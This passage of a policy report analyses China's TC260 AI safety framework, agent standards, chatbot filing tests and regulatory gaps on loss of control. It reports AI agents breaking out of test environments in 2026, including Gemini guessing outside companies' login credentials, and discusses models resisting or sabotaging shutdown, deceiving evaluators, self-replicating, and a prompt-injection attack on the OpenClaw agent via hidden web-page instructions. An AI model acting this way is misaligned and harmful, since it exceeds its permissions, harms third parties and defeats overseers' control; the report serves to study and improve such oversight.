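| Grade if the scores are averaged | 2 (moderate) | 4 (major) |
| Grade if the highest score decides | 3 (considerable) | 5 (extremely serious) |

Both methods raise the agent two levels, although the model hasn't changed. That is sensible, because the same mistake can now do far more damage. But the methods differ by a full level both times, so a company that wanted lighter safeguards would choose the average. It is also unclear which score permissions should affect. The example counts them under the nature of the application, but an assessor could reasonably say that an agent acting without approval is operating at a higher level of intelligence, and raise that score too.

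A more serious weakness of the scheme is that averaging the scores can understate the risk of losing control of an unreleased model. A powerful model that a laboratory is still testing might score 5 for intelligence but only 1 each for application and scale, because it has no customers. Its average would be 2.3, close to moderate, yet the 2026 break-ins that TC260 cites happened during tests. Grading by the highest score would put this model in the top level, which seems better for this risk. Averaging would do less harm for most other risks in the framework, such as biased hiring software, because scale and application matter more for them.

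### Agents with identities and permissions

Version 3.0 adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It is about nine pages long in the Chinese text, compared with two for the appendix on trustworthy AI that TC260 kept from version 2.0.

OhmyNews compares the agent appendix to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent its own identity, as it would a new employee, and grants it only the permissions it needs. A person has to approve high-risk operations. When the organisation retires an agent, it cancels the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. OhmyNews concludes that China has redefined agents as actors within an organisation and now governs at the level of the actor rather than the model.

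That conclusion may be a little overstated, because these are mostly standard computer security rules that administrators have long applied to ordinary software accounts. But familiar rules have an advantage, because inspectors know how to check them. They can ask for the list of agents, compare each one's permissions with its job, and test whether a retired agent's password still works. In a television interview carried by 杭州网 in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. His comparison fits these measures much better than it does a general call for human control.

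The appendix also clearly improves on version 2.0's treatment of human approval. "High-risk operations" is still open to interpretation, but a company can at least list them. The rule on retirement addresses the risk that a simple stop button may end an agent's main process but leave running other processes the agent started.

Permissions are less effective against an agent that gets round them. Google's Gemini guessed login credentials when it entered outside companies' systems in May 2026. A well-kept record of the credentials Google had given it would not have prevented that. Identity rules would mainly help afterwards, when investigators need to know which agent did what and who was responsible for it.

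Even the identity system is unfinished. OhmyNews mentions a document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, and China's digital development plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for further standards. According to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*, the plan does not yet prescribe how to authenticate an agent's identity or establish its authority to act for a user. The plan also aims to raise the adoption of agents and new intelligent devices from 40 percent in 2025 to more than 90 percent by 2030, so agents may well spread faster than the means of identifying them. It does not explain how those figures are calculated.

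In version 3.0, OhmyNews reports, the principles in the trustworthy AI appendix include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These concern relations between states, so a developer could hardly test its model against them. Human control, the first principle on the 2025 list, is easier to test, but the agent appendix now gives companies more practical instructions for it than a list of principles can.

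### No published stopping point

To know when to halt, a developer would need a rule that specifies a dangerous ability, a test for it, a result that counts as failure, and a consequence. Under a hypothetical rule, a company would not release a model that copies itself to another server in more than two of 100 trials. None of the framework's three versions is known to contain such a rule.

Version 1.0 came closest to setting a capability threshold. TC260 proposed registering systems once their computing power and reasoning ability reached "a certain threshold", but it gave no figure, and registration is a much weaker measure than halting training or release. For version 2.0, the detailed accounts by SESEC, Geopolitechs and Sheehan and Singer mention no numerical capability threshold, no specific evaluation that developers must run and no condition for halting training or release. The top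 level of the grading scheme, "extremely serious risk", would be a natural place for such a condition, since the label alone gives developers little guidance.

Accounts of version 3.0 don't mention a stopping rule either. TC260's call to study agreed norms on catastrophic risks suggests that the main decisions have yet to be made. TC260 also promises timely measures against threats to human survival, but doesn't specify what would count as timely.

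Without a fixed threshold, each company has to decide how much danger is too much when it already has a finished model, a launch date and competitors, all of which push it towards release. There is still a reasonable case for leaving a threshold out. Geopolitechs describes the first version as a toolbox that prepared for more detailed rules, and developers can train models to pass a fixed test. A threshold that suited the chatbots of 2024 could also have been useless for the agents of 2026, although TC260 revises the framework every year and could revise a threshold too.

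### Stopping a model that anyone can download

Open-weight models make the lack of a stopping rule more serious. In version 2.0, TC260 warned that defects in a published model could spread to products that other companies build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train malicious models. Its countermeasure was to better assess how security flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer rightly call this unsatisfying. A company may learn from an assessment that its product has inherited a flaw, but the assessment doesn't stop anyone from downloading a model to remove its safeguards.

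TC260 describes the problem much more precisely in version 3.0. It says that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open-source model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because their rules are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. The remedy, as reported, has improved less. Wen told China Central Television, in interview excerpts that China Daily published, that version 3.0 calls for stronger management of open-source ecosystem safety and supply chain safety. This might lead to something useful, such as checks by the websites that host models, but for now it is another call to strengthen something, which was the weakness of the 2025 version.

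If a developer finds, a month after releasing a model's weights, that the model resists being shut down, the developer can stop every copy on its own servers and go back to an earlier version. It can also remove the official download, publish a corrected model for users willing to switch, and ask cloud companies to stop offering the faulty one. But it can't reach copies on other people's computers, whose owners can delete any stop mechanism that came with the model. Training the model to accept shutdown doesn't solve this, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. Leaving weapons data out of the training data lasts somewhat better, since a user would have to find the missing material and add it.

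People can still stop a downloaded model by switching off the machine it runs on, but thousands of separate operators control those machines. Some will not notice that anything is wrong, and criminals using the model to attack other people's systems will not want to stop it. Cloud companies could shut down copies that operators leave running, but only those on their own equipment.

Open weights do have a safety advantage. According to The Standard, Chinese developers argue that cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify such models for defensive work. Independent researchers can also download a model and test how it responds to shutdown commands without needing the developer's permission. If they find a fault, however, correcting the copies already in use is as hard for them as for the developer.

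A company that publishes a model's weights can't reliably withdraw the model afterward, so its last dependable chance to stop it is before release. A named test and a threshold would matter more to such a company than to one that keeps its models on its own servers and can withdraw them after a mistake.

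## Turning the framework into technical standards

TC260 also writes technical standards, which are the usual place for tests and thresholds, so the framework itself doesn't have to include them. Since the first framework came out in 2024, the committee has published a plan for AI safety standards, a guide to AI emergencies and several texts on agents. It is also responsible for producing a mandatory standard on agents. The known texts deal mostly with harmful content, data leaks and permissions, and contain very little about AI that escapes human control.

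### How a Chinese standard is made

A national standard starts as a project that SAC, the national standards agency, must approve. The approval notice gives the project a number and a deadline, and lists the responsible ministry, the technical committee and the main drafters. The drafters write a text, publish it for comment, revise it and submit it for technical review. They then send a final version for approval and release. For a mandatory standard, the State Council approves the final version or authorises another body to do so.

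Drafters also have to explain their choices. *《智能网联汽车时空数据安全处理基本要求》编制说明* (2024), the drafting note for a mandatory standard on location data from connected cars, has sections on the reasons for the main requirements, how major disagreements were handled, and the transition period between release and enforcement. A similar note for the agent standard could show whether anyone proposed a shutdown test and why the drafters kept or dropped it.

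The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves far more recommended standards than mandatory ones. Its *国家标准委关于下达2026年第七批推荐性国家标准计划及相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) covers 397 recommended projects, while the notice that includes the agent standard covers 29 mandatory ones. Being on the mandatory list is a sign of priority but not necessarily of alarm, since the list also includes standards for hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs.

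TC260 can issue a practice guide without SAC's approval, which makes guides much faster to produce. This helps explain why the committee's finished work on AI emergencies and its early work on agents took that form.

| Project | Kind of document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System V1.0 | Plan for future standards | Draft published January 2025; no revision by spring 2026 |
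| Labelling of AI-generated content | Mandatory standard | In force |
| Grading of AI risks | Planned national standard | Call for drafters September 2025; on TC260's priority list in April 2026 |
| AI emergency response | Practice guide | Released 22 September 2025 |
| Safe use of the OpenClaw agent | Practice guide | Draft published by spring 2026 |
| Eight standards from TC260's agent report | Proposals | Six with priority for the next one to two years |
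| AI safety in six fields | Sector standards | Close to public comment in July 2026 |
| Agent interconnection (GB/Z 185-2026) | Seven guidance standards | Released June 2026 |
| Security of interactions between agents | Practice guide | Draft; consultation due to close 12 August 2026 |
| Basic safety requirements for agent applications | Mandatory standard | Project approved 27 June 2026; due around December 2027 |

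### A plan for the first framework

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 published a draft called the AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), which maps the existing and future standards that would put the framework into practice. Sheehan and Singer describe the draft, as does Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* #26, but neither mentions an entry on AI escaping human control. The framework offered little basis for such an entry at the time, because TC260 did not add circuit breakers and the principle of preventing loss of control until version 2.0, eight months later.

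TC260 had not updated the plan for version 2.0 by spring 2026, but in March it set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. Previously, one group had covered AI along with other new technologies, such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, chairs WG9, and its vice-chairs include people from CNCERT-CC and a police research institute. At the first meeting, Zhou called for the group to anticipate frontier risks. WG9's tasks include proposing a structured system of standards, so Concordia AI thought a revised plan might be among its first priorities. Concordia AI has since joined WG9, so it has a closer view of the work but is no longer an outside observer.

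The six priorities TC260 published in April 2026 are more ordinary than Zhou's remark might suggest. They cover grading the security of AI applications, assessing companies' security maturity, human-like chat services, agent safety, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. Loss of control doesn't have an item of its own, though it could come up under agent safety or guardrails.

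Risk grading has been on the agenda longest. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 in September 2025, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for sorting AI risks into categories and levels. Sheehan and Singer reasonably cite this quick move as evidence that the framework was already producing standards. But the item on the 2026 list refers to AI applications. If the finished standard has the same scope, a company might not have to grade a powerful model that it is still testing and has not built into a product.

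WG9's second plenary meeting, in May 2026, drew more than 350 people from over 200 organisations and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The third, in July, also dealt with standards for particular industries. According to a post on Sina, *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), AI safety standards in six fields would soon go out for comment. Such standards would be an obvious way to adapt TC260's grading scheme to each field, but a less obvious way to deal with a model that evades shutdown, since that could happen in any sector or in a laboratory not tied to one.

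### An emergency guide without loss of control

On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a principle, TC260 released its practice guide on responding to AI emergencies. *AI Safety in China* #23 reports that the guide doesn't mention loss of control. It covers frontier risks only through brief references to cyberattacks that use AI.

The guide sorts incidents into three types. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, such as a model explaining hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks and poisoned training data, and cyberattacks include tampering with a model or overloading a service. A company rates each incident on a four-level scale based on the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. The top level is for cases such as large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

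These categories would not fit well with the kind of break-in that occurred several times in 2026. Suppose a company's coding agent gets out of a test environment and starts guessing a hospital's passwords. The guide's examples of cyberattacks are attacks on AI systems, but here the AI system is the attacker. If engineers cut the agent off before it gets in, there is almost no damage, so the incident would probably receive the lowest rating or none. But a regulator would want to hear about such a near miss, because it shows that the isolation failed.

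Much of the guide would still be useful in such a case. TC260 advises companies to form response teams, hold drills and monitor a model's inputs, outputs and system traffic, with automatic alerts. They should contain a serious incident, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model, report it to the regulator and review it afterwards. Concordia AI argues that this builds capacity that China could later apply to frontier risks. That seems right, since a team that has practised suspending a service will be faster in any emergency. The easiest improvement would be to add a fourth type of incident, for systems that act outside their permissions or resist being stopped, with a duty to report near misses.

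### From OpenClaw to agent standards

In early 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China, made TC260's work on agents more urgent. In February the industry ministry warned of security flaws in some versions, and in March CNCERT-CC described attacks that hide instructions in web pages to make the agent leak data. TC260 responded with a draft practice guide that covers installation through removal and helps users choose a cloud service. Concordia AI expected the episode to speed up work on the agent standards already in preparation.

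TC260's report on agents sets out a longer programme. According to Concordia AI, the report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, matches each threat with countermeasures, and proposes eight new standards, six of them priorities for the next one to two years. The first is a general security framework for agents, and others cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among agents and the grading of agent applications. The testing standard matters most for loss of control, since it could include instructions for laboratories to check whether an agent accepts a stop command. Whether it will do so is uncertain, because the report focuses on the near term.

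Work on standards for connections between agents has moved fastest. On 29 July 2026, TC260 opened a two-week consultation on a practice guide for secure interaction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports that the draft covers how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. MLex sees the agent rules as extending Chinese AI governance from content and training data to systems that act by themselves.

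The market regulator had already published seven standards on agent interconnection, GB/Z 185-2026, in June. They cover technical matters such as how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another and use tools. The code GB/Z marks them as voluntary guidance, but etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026) reports that the regulator plans to make the standards on identity codes mandatory when the time is right. ByteDance's Volcano Engine, Xiaomi, Kuaishou and Lenovo helped draft the series.

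The industry ministry has since given the identity codes some force without waiting for a mandatory standard. Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* (2026) describes a ministry notice on phones, tablets and other devices with built-in agents. These devices must pass tests before they can connect to China's networks, and the ministry says their agents should have unique identity codes, with reference to the interconnection standards. A phone maker that wants approval therefore has a good reason to follow those standards.

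etnet's *智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放* (2026) reports that organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes by 21 July. The codes have probably advanced so quickly because everyone involved benefits, since officials can trace agents and companies can reuse standard components and bring products to market sooner. It is also easy to check whether an agent has a code. A standard on stopping agents would be harder to advance, because companies would have to pay for the tests and would gain little commercially until something went wrong.

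### The mandatory standard on agents

On 27 June 2026 SAC approved the project for a mandatory standard called 智能体应用安全基本要求, or basic safety requirements for agent applications. The approval notice, Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), puts the CAC in charge and entrusts the technical work to TC260. The drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT-CC. They have 18 months, until about the end of December 2027, which is the longest period for any of the 29 projects in the notice, most of which revise existing standards.

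The notice doesn't define the standard's scope. The fullest description is in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), an article from the newspaper 人民邮电报 (People's Posts and Telecommunications News) on Xinhua's website. It says the standard focuses on agent products and services for the public, and that the drafters should turn broad safety limits into requirements that companies can implement and testers can check. Regulators would then have a legal basis for supervision, technical testing and decisions on market access. If the standard included a test of whether an agent can be stopped, a developer could have to pass it before launch.

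The newspaper names the growing threats as leaks of information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and drift from the user's intent. It doesn't mention deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown. Some of the listed threats overlap with these behaviours. Strict permissions could prevent an agent from copying itself to another server, for instance, and an agent that disables its stop mechanism has presumably departed from what its user wanted. But a drafter could also satisfy the item on intent by testing whether an agent books the right flight. Deception is the hardest to fit under any of the listed threats, because an agent can finish the task as the user intended and lie about how it did so.

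The focus on public products may leave a bigger gap than the missing words do. The 2026 break-ins happened during tests, and a standard for consumer agents might not apply to a laboratory that runs a new model in a badly isolated test environment. It could also fail to cover a company that publishes a model's weights but leaves others to build the agent. The company selling the finished product would then have to meet the requirements, although it may know less about the model's behaviour than the original developer.

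The choice of drafters also suggests a focus on ordinary security. China Mobile is a telecoms operator, and the newspaper says it has developed security technology for every stage of an agent's task. CNCERT-CC handles computer emergencies. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Moonshot and ByteDance are not among the named drafters, though they could join or comment later. Their absence makes it harder for them to weaken the draft at the start, but it also means that the companies with the most experience of training advanced Chinese models are not leading the work on testing them.

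News coverage up to early December 2026 doesn't mention a public draft. The drafters were less than halfway through their schedule by then, so this isn't a sign of delay. Zhao Jingwu observes in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务* (2026), an article in the newspaper Legal Daily, that the technology, business models and division of labour for agents have yet to settle. If the drafters use all their time and allow a transition period, companies would first have to comply around 2028, when a requirement that suits today's agents may make little sense.

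### What happens to the stop button

In version 2.0 of the framework, TC260 recommended that systems be interruptible. This provision is a good one to trace through the standards because it is concrete enough for drafters to turn into a test.

The emergency guide includes a weaker version of it, in which the company suspends a service in response to bad content, a data problem or an outside attack. The guide does not cover an AI system that interferes with the attempt to suspend the service.

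The "system intervention mechanisms" in TC260's agent report are closer to the original idea, but it is a research report and only proposes measures for future standards. The draft guide on OpenClaw gives individual users a simpler remedy, which is to remove the program. That should be enough if a misbehaving agent has stayed on one computer.

The provision is absent from the seven interconnection standards, none of which is about stopping an agent. This is unfortunate, because connected agents are harder to stop. For example, a traveller might ask an agent to arrange a trip, and it might pass the flight to one company's agent and the hotel to another's. When the traveller presses stop, the first agent halts, but the other two may carry on booking. For the button to work, each agent would have to pass the command on, and each company would have to accept it from a system it doesn't control.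 The guide on secure interaction would be a good place for a rule on passing on stop commands.

Some form of the provision will probably appear in the mandatory standard. The CAC is in charge of the standard, and a duty to provide a stop button would fit the policy on agents that it helped to issue in May 2026. Compliance would also be easy to check. Zhao's description of an out-of-control agent suggests that a button alone would be too slow. Such an agent can search for weaknesses and try passwords without tiring, while the defenders still depend on people. An automatic circuit breaker would have to stop the agent first, and a person would then decide whether to restart it.

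Of the framework's assumptions, the one technical standards are most likely to omit is that the AI system might resist control. A standard can require a stop button but test it only on agents that cooperate. A better test would give the agent a task that it can't finish if it accepts the stop command, and put the shutdown script where the agent could change it. The tester would then check whether the agent leaves the script alone and whether a second switch that the agent can't reach works regardless. So far the circuit breaker has been carried over most clearly into a voluntary text, the agent pact of November 2026, which includes a mechanism for cutting off abnormal behaviour.

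### A domestic roadmap or a diplomatic text

The standards are also the best available evidence on whether TC260 wrote the framework mainly for domestic or foreign readers. Sheehan and Singer call the framework a roadmap for the Chinese bureaucracy, and the pace of work on the standards mostly supports them. Within ten days of version 2.0, TC260 had released the emergency guide and begun to look for drafters for the grading standard. It has since created WG9 and taken on a mandatory standard. Two hundred organisations have discussed 16 proposed standards, which would hardly be necessary if the government wanted only a text to show at international meetings.

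There is also evidence that the standards are meant to have influence abroad. The agent standard is the only one of the 29 mandatory projects for which SAC also ordered an English version. The interconnection standards already have an English translation, which organisers presented at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. etnet reports plans to translate them into Russian and Arabic and promote them in Southeast Asia. 人民邮电报 describes the mandatory standard as a way for China to gain influence over international rules on agents. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has its own work item on the subject, *Security requirements and guidelines for Artificial Intelligence agent*, and the newspaper says China Mobile's work on agents drew on earlier research at the ITU.

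A translation by itself is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive. SAC ordered 41 English versions alongside its batch of 397 recommended projects, and foreign companies that sell agents in China will need to read the rules. More importantly, China can promote a standard abroad more convincingly if its own companies have to follow it, so wanting foreign influence may give it a reason to enforce the rules at home.

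Some of these standards might have appeared without the framework, which weakens the roadmap argument. Sheehan and Singer's main example of a finished result is the labelling of AI-generated content, but China already had rules on labelling synthetic content before 2024. OpenClaw also gave TC260 a practical reason to work on agents. SAC approved the mandatory agent standard 11 weeks before version 3.0 of the framework appeared with its long appendix on agents, so in this case the framework may have followed the standards work as much as led it.

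Sheehan and Singer still have the stronger argument on most of the framework, because TC260 has clearly used it to organise domestic work. Their argument is much weaker on loss of control in the strong sense. More than two years after TC260 first warned that AI might compete with humans for control, no finished standard is known to require a test for deception, self-replication or resistance to shutdown. The comment draft of the mandatory agent standard will be the first good chance to see whether that is changing.

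## What Chinese law makes developers file and test

A company must complete a filing with the CAC before it offers a chatbot to the public in China. This filing gives the government its strongest leverage over a new model, and it includes tests with sample sizes and pass marks. The tests cover the content a model produces, but none checks whether people can still control the model. Most of the other official texts that mention loss of control are too general or too weak to make a developer test for it.

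### How a company files a chatbot

The duty to file comes from the interim measures on generative AI services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. It applies to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category broad enough to include any general-purpose chatbot. Article 17 requires a security assessment, and SESEC explains that TC260 set the standard for it in TC260-003, a technical document titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document was the basis for the national standard GB/T 45654, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

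The company either tests its own service or hires an outside firm to do it. Under TC260-003, the tester checks the service against every provision on training data, the model, safety measures and test materials. For each provision, the tester records whether the service conforms, does not conform, or is not covered, and attaches evidence. The company submits the resulting report as part of its filing.

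An application can still succeed if the service fails a provision. The company can show that a different measure works just as well, or explain how it plans to meet the requirement later. The conclusion in the report is then that the service partially meets the requirements, and the regulator decides whether that is good enough.

If the company does its own testing, the report needs three signatures: those of its legal representative, the manager responsible for the safety assessment and the manager responsible for the legal part. The legal representative can sign twice if he or she also holds one of the other posts. This makes it harder for senior managers to claim they didn't know the results, but the testing still isn't independent, since the same company can write the questions, run the test and mark the answers. Regulators can also use the standard, GB/T 45654, for their own checks.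 It lists which records to inspect, how many to sample and which staff to interview.

The main tests have the same pass marks in both documents.

| Test | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model answers risky questions | 1,000 questions for each checking method | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
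| Model faces questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Model faces questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

"Acceptable" means free of all 31 risks listed in the appendix. GB/T 45654 is somewhat stricter about training data, because it applies the sample sizes separately to text, images, audio and video. It is looser about the marks in the table, because only the 90 percent mark for answers is in the main text. The others are in an appendix "for reference", although a company that wants a smooth filing will presumably treat them as requirements.

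Because of the last test, a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary heroes. A model fails if it declines to discuss them or discusses them in the wrong way.

### Thirty-one risks, all about content

The list of risks has five groups. Eight risks concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine concern discrimination. Five concern commercial wrongdoing, such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine and finance.

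The government requires more test questions for the risks it considers most important. A company needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the other 14.

Testers can find all 31 risks by reading a model's output, so the list is a poor fit for agents. An agent could answer every question politely and accurately, copy itself to another server during a routine task, and still pass every test in the table, because none of them covers what an agent does with its tools.

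In the general provisions of its February 2024 document, TC260 tells companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, self-replicate and self-modify. It also tells them to focus on the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The document came out more than six months before the framework that Reuters treats as China's first explicit warning about AI escaping human control. The passage on long-term risks doesn't describe AI competing with humanity, but it names two of the behaviours that researchers now test for.

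However, the warning, which treats deception and self-replication as risks to watch, is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8. A company therefore didn't have to test for either risk, give a result or mention them in its report.

The national standard, GB/T 45654, is the text closest to a launch condition, but it has less on loss of control than the advisory document it grew out of. It omits the warning and doesn't mention deception, self-replication, self-modification, or biological or chemical weapons. The authorities issued it in April 2025, five months before TC260 made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, so the drafters may have seen the subject as less pressing than they would have later. They may also have thought a general call for caution didn't belong in a standard that assessors must check point by point.

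A few of the standard's requirements could indirectly help with loss of control. Companies must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently. They must have emergency measures for problems they find while the service is running, and a system for repeating their own safety assessment after an important update. They must also separate the computers used for training from those that answer users.

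The backdoor check is the closest to a search for concealed behaviour, but it usually covers only what an attacker planted, whereas a model may learn to deceive its evaluators on its own. The separation rule is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access, and a company can meet it by putting the two systems on different virtual networks. It doesn't require the company to disconnect a test environment from the internet, which would have been more useful in the 2026 break-ins.

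Adding a loss-of-control test to the filing process would be fairly easy, because companies already have to report on each provision separately. Setting the pass mark would be harder. A company can pass the existing content test with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which may be tolerable when a bad answer is an insult or an error. Under the same rule, a model that sabotaged its own shutdown in 50 out of 1,000 trials would pass. A useful test for loss of control would need a much lower limit, and probably an investigation of every failure.

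Three of the five developers helped to write these documents. Alibaba Cloud is listed as a drafter of both, Zhipu of the first and DeepSeek of the second. Neither list names Moonshot or ByteDance. These three therefore had a chance to comment on the tests they would face. In the introduction to its translation of GB/T 45654, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because competition in the Chinese industry is so fierce and companies replace their models so quickly. This objection seems stronger for the detailed rules on training data, which inspectors can only sample, than for the tests on answers, which a regulator can repeat.

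### Models that never go through filing

Filing begins when a company offers a service to the public. In a *Science* article summarised by AI Safety in China, Chinese legal scholars and industry specialists, including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, explain that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They regard this as good for innovation but accept that misuse of open models could create "extreme risks", and they suggest a more cautious approach to frontier models.

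The first gap is models that a company uses only internally. A developer could train a strong coding model and give it to 500 of its own engineers, who would use it to build the next model. Because the public can't use it, the developer would have nothing to file. Yet it may be the company's most capable model, and it may have access to source code, training systems and the weights of other models. If AI begins to speed up its own improvement, as TC260 warns in version 3.0 of the framework, this will probably happen inside a company first.

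A filing system that starts at launch can also miss risks from testing before release. A company may run a new model for months, with tools and network access, before it prepares a public service, so the dangerous part of the work may be over by the time it files. The 2026 incidents in which models got out of test environments all happened before release, so such a system would not have covered them.

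The second gap concerns open weights. A company that uploads a model for download, but doesn't run a public service with it, has no service to file. Another company that turns those weights into a chatbot for the Chinese public must file the chatbot. Under TC260-003, that second company had to build on a foundation model already on file, which gave the original developer a reason to file it. The current standard, GB/T 45654, has no such requirement and only recommends that the service tell the public which foundation model it uses. The CAC may still insist on a filed model in practice.

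This gap is smaller than it seems for the five developers, because all of them offer chatbots or paid access to their models in China, and both documents count access through a programming interface as a service. Many of the models they release openly will therefore be closely related to models that went through the tests. The tests also apply to a model's answers before any filter removes the bad ones, so a company can't pass with a filter alone. It has to train the model to give acceptable answers, and the effects of that training are in the weights that people abroad download.

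This helps with political content and insults, at least until someone retrains the model. It doesn't help with loss of control, because the tests don't cover it. A developer could complete the filing for its chatbot and release the same weights without ever checking whether the model accepts a shutdown command.

### Why the new AI clause adds no duty

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, ranks far above any standard. Its new Article 20 makes AI safety part of national law but doesn't require developers to do anything.

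According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter published by Concordia AI, the article commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power. It also commits the state to improving ethical guidelines, strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, and promoting the use of AI in cybersecurity. The article is in a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, which describes what the government will do. Concordia AI therefore sees it mainly as a policy signal and concludes that it creates no binding obligations for developers and addresses no specific AI risk.

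Concordia AI's reading seems right, because Article 20 currently requires nothing specific of companies, whereas the 2023 measures require an assessment. The article might still matter later, because ministries can only make binding regulations within the powers that laws give them. A CAC rule on testing frontier models would have a stronger legal basis now that a national law mentions risk monitoring and safety oversight of AI.

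### The May 2026 Opinions on agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued their Implementation Opinions on AI agents. In item 8, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, they tell the industry to guard against "loss of operational control", along with the ordinary security problems of data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities.

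The Cyberspace Administration of China used a slightly different phrase when it presented the document to the press. In its *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official says that agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions bring risks such as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and 行为失控, or loss of control over behaviour. Tang (2026), in *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents*, an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, translates the last phrase as "behavioral malfunction", which may well be closer to what most officials meant. Still, the official attributed the problem to autonomy and permissions, which would also make an agent hard to stop.

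The Opinions divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that the agent may make alone. An agent that books travel might compare flights alone, ask before paying, and leave signing contracts to the user. The Opinions also call for traceable records of what agents do in important settings.

Writers disagree about the document's status, and so about how much of it a company must follow. Geopolitechs calls it a policy framework, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls it guidelines, and Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes it as high-level opinions. But at least one secondary report says it became enforceable on 15 July 2026.

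The text of the Opinions supports the first three descriptions. It sets no start date, penalties or deadlines, and it doesn't specify which companies must do what. Much of it tells officials and industry to "study", "explore" or "encourage" something. The 2023 measures on generative AI, by contrast, came out as a numbered order, the usual form for a binding regulation in China. The Opinions are therefore a statement of policy, and ignoring them does not in itself break the law. The date of 15 July probably comes from separate rules on human-like AI services, which took effect that day.

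The Opinions may still lead to binding duties. Under Item 11, the CAC and other regulators will decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, and will apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. They are to do this under existing laws, regulations and standards, so each measure would need a legal basis outside the Opinions. The mandatory agent standard that SAC approved seven weeks later could supply part of that basis. For everyday entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, platform rules and self-regulation.

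This division makes sense for most harms, since a mistake by a medical agent usually matters more than one by an agent that writes meeting notes, but it works less well for loss of control. A coding agent may count as an office tool, yet it can run programs, install packages and look for passwords. Regulators who sort agents only by where people use them could put one of the riskiest kinds in the lightest category. They would do better to also consider an agent's abilities and permissions, as TC260's grading scheme does with its separate factor for intelligence.

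Product recall would give the regulator a new power if it became law, but developers recalling open weights could do little more than ask users to delete the copies they had downloaded.

Geopolitechs suggests that the document treats extreme risks modestly because many Chinese experts find the American scenarios of autonomous agents unrealistic. These experts argue that the scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas in practice people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, and can shut it down. They have a point, since even a very clever agent can't do much harm with a small budget on a locked-down computer.

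The experts' argument depends on the limits holding, and they failed in the 2026 break-ins. A badly set limit and a model able to get round it were enough, without unlimited resources. The argument therefore supports testing the limits before relying on them, which the Opinions encourage but don't require.

The government also has reasons not to restrict agents, which the Opinions promote in 19 areas, including power dispatch, medical diagnosis, court work and traffic control. Geopolitechs describes the approach as deploying first and governing along the way. This may work when people can notice and correct a system's mistakes, but less well when the system conceals them.

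### Ethics review before the public sees a model

Ethics review, unlike filing, can apply to a project while it is still research. China's general measures on science and technology ethics, in force since December 2023, require outside experts to review certain projects after an institution's own ethics committee has approved them. These include highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or personal health. A company developing an agent to control a chemical plant or choose drug doses could therefore face outside review long before it has a product to file.

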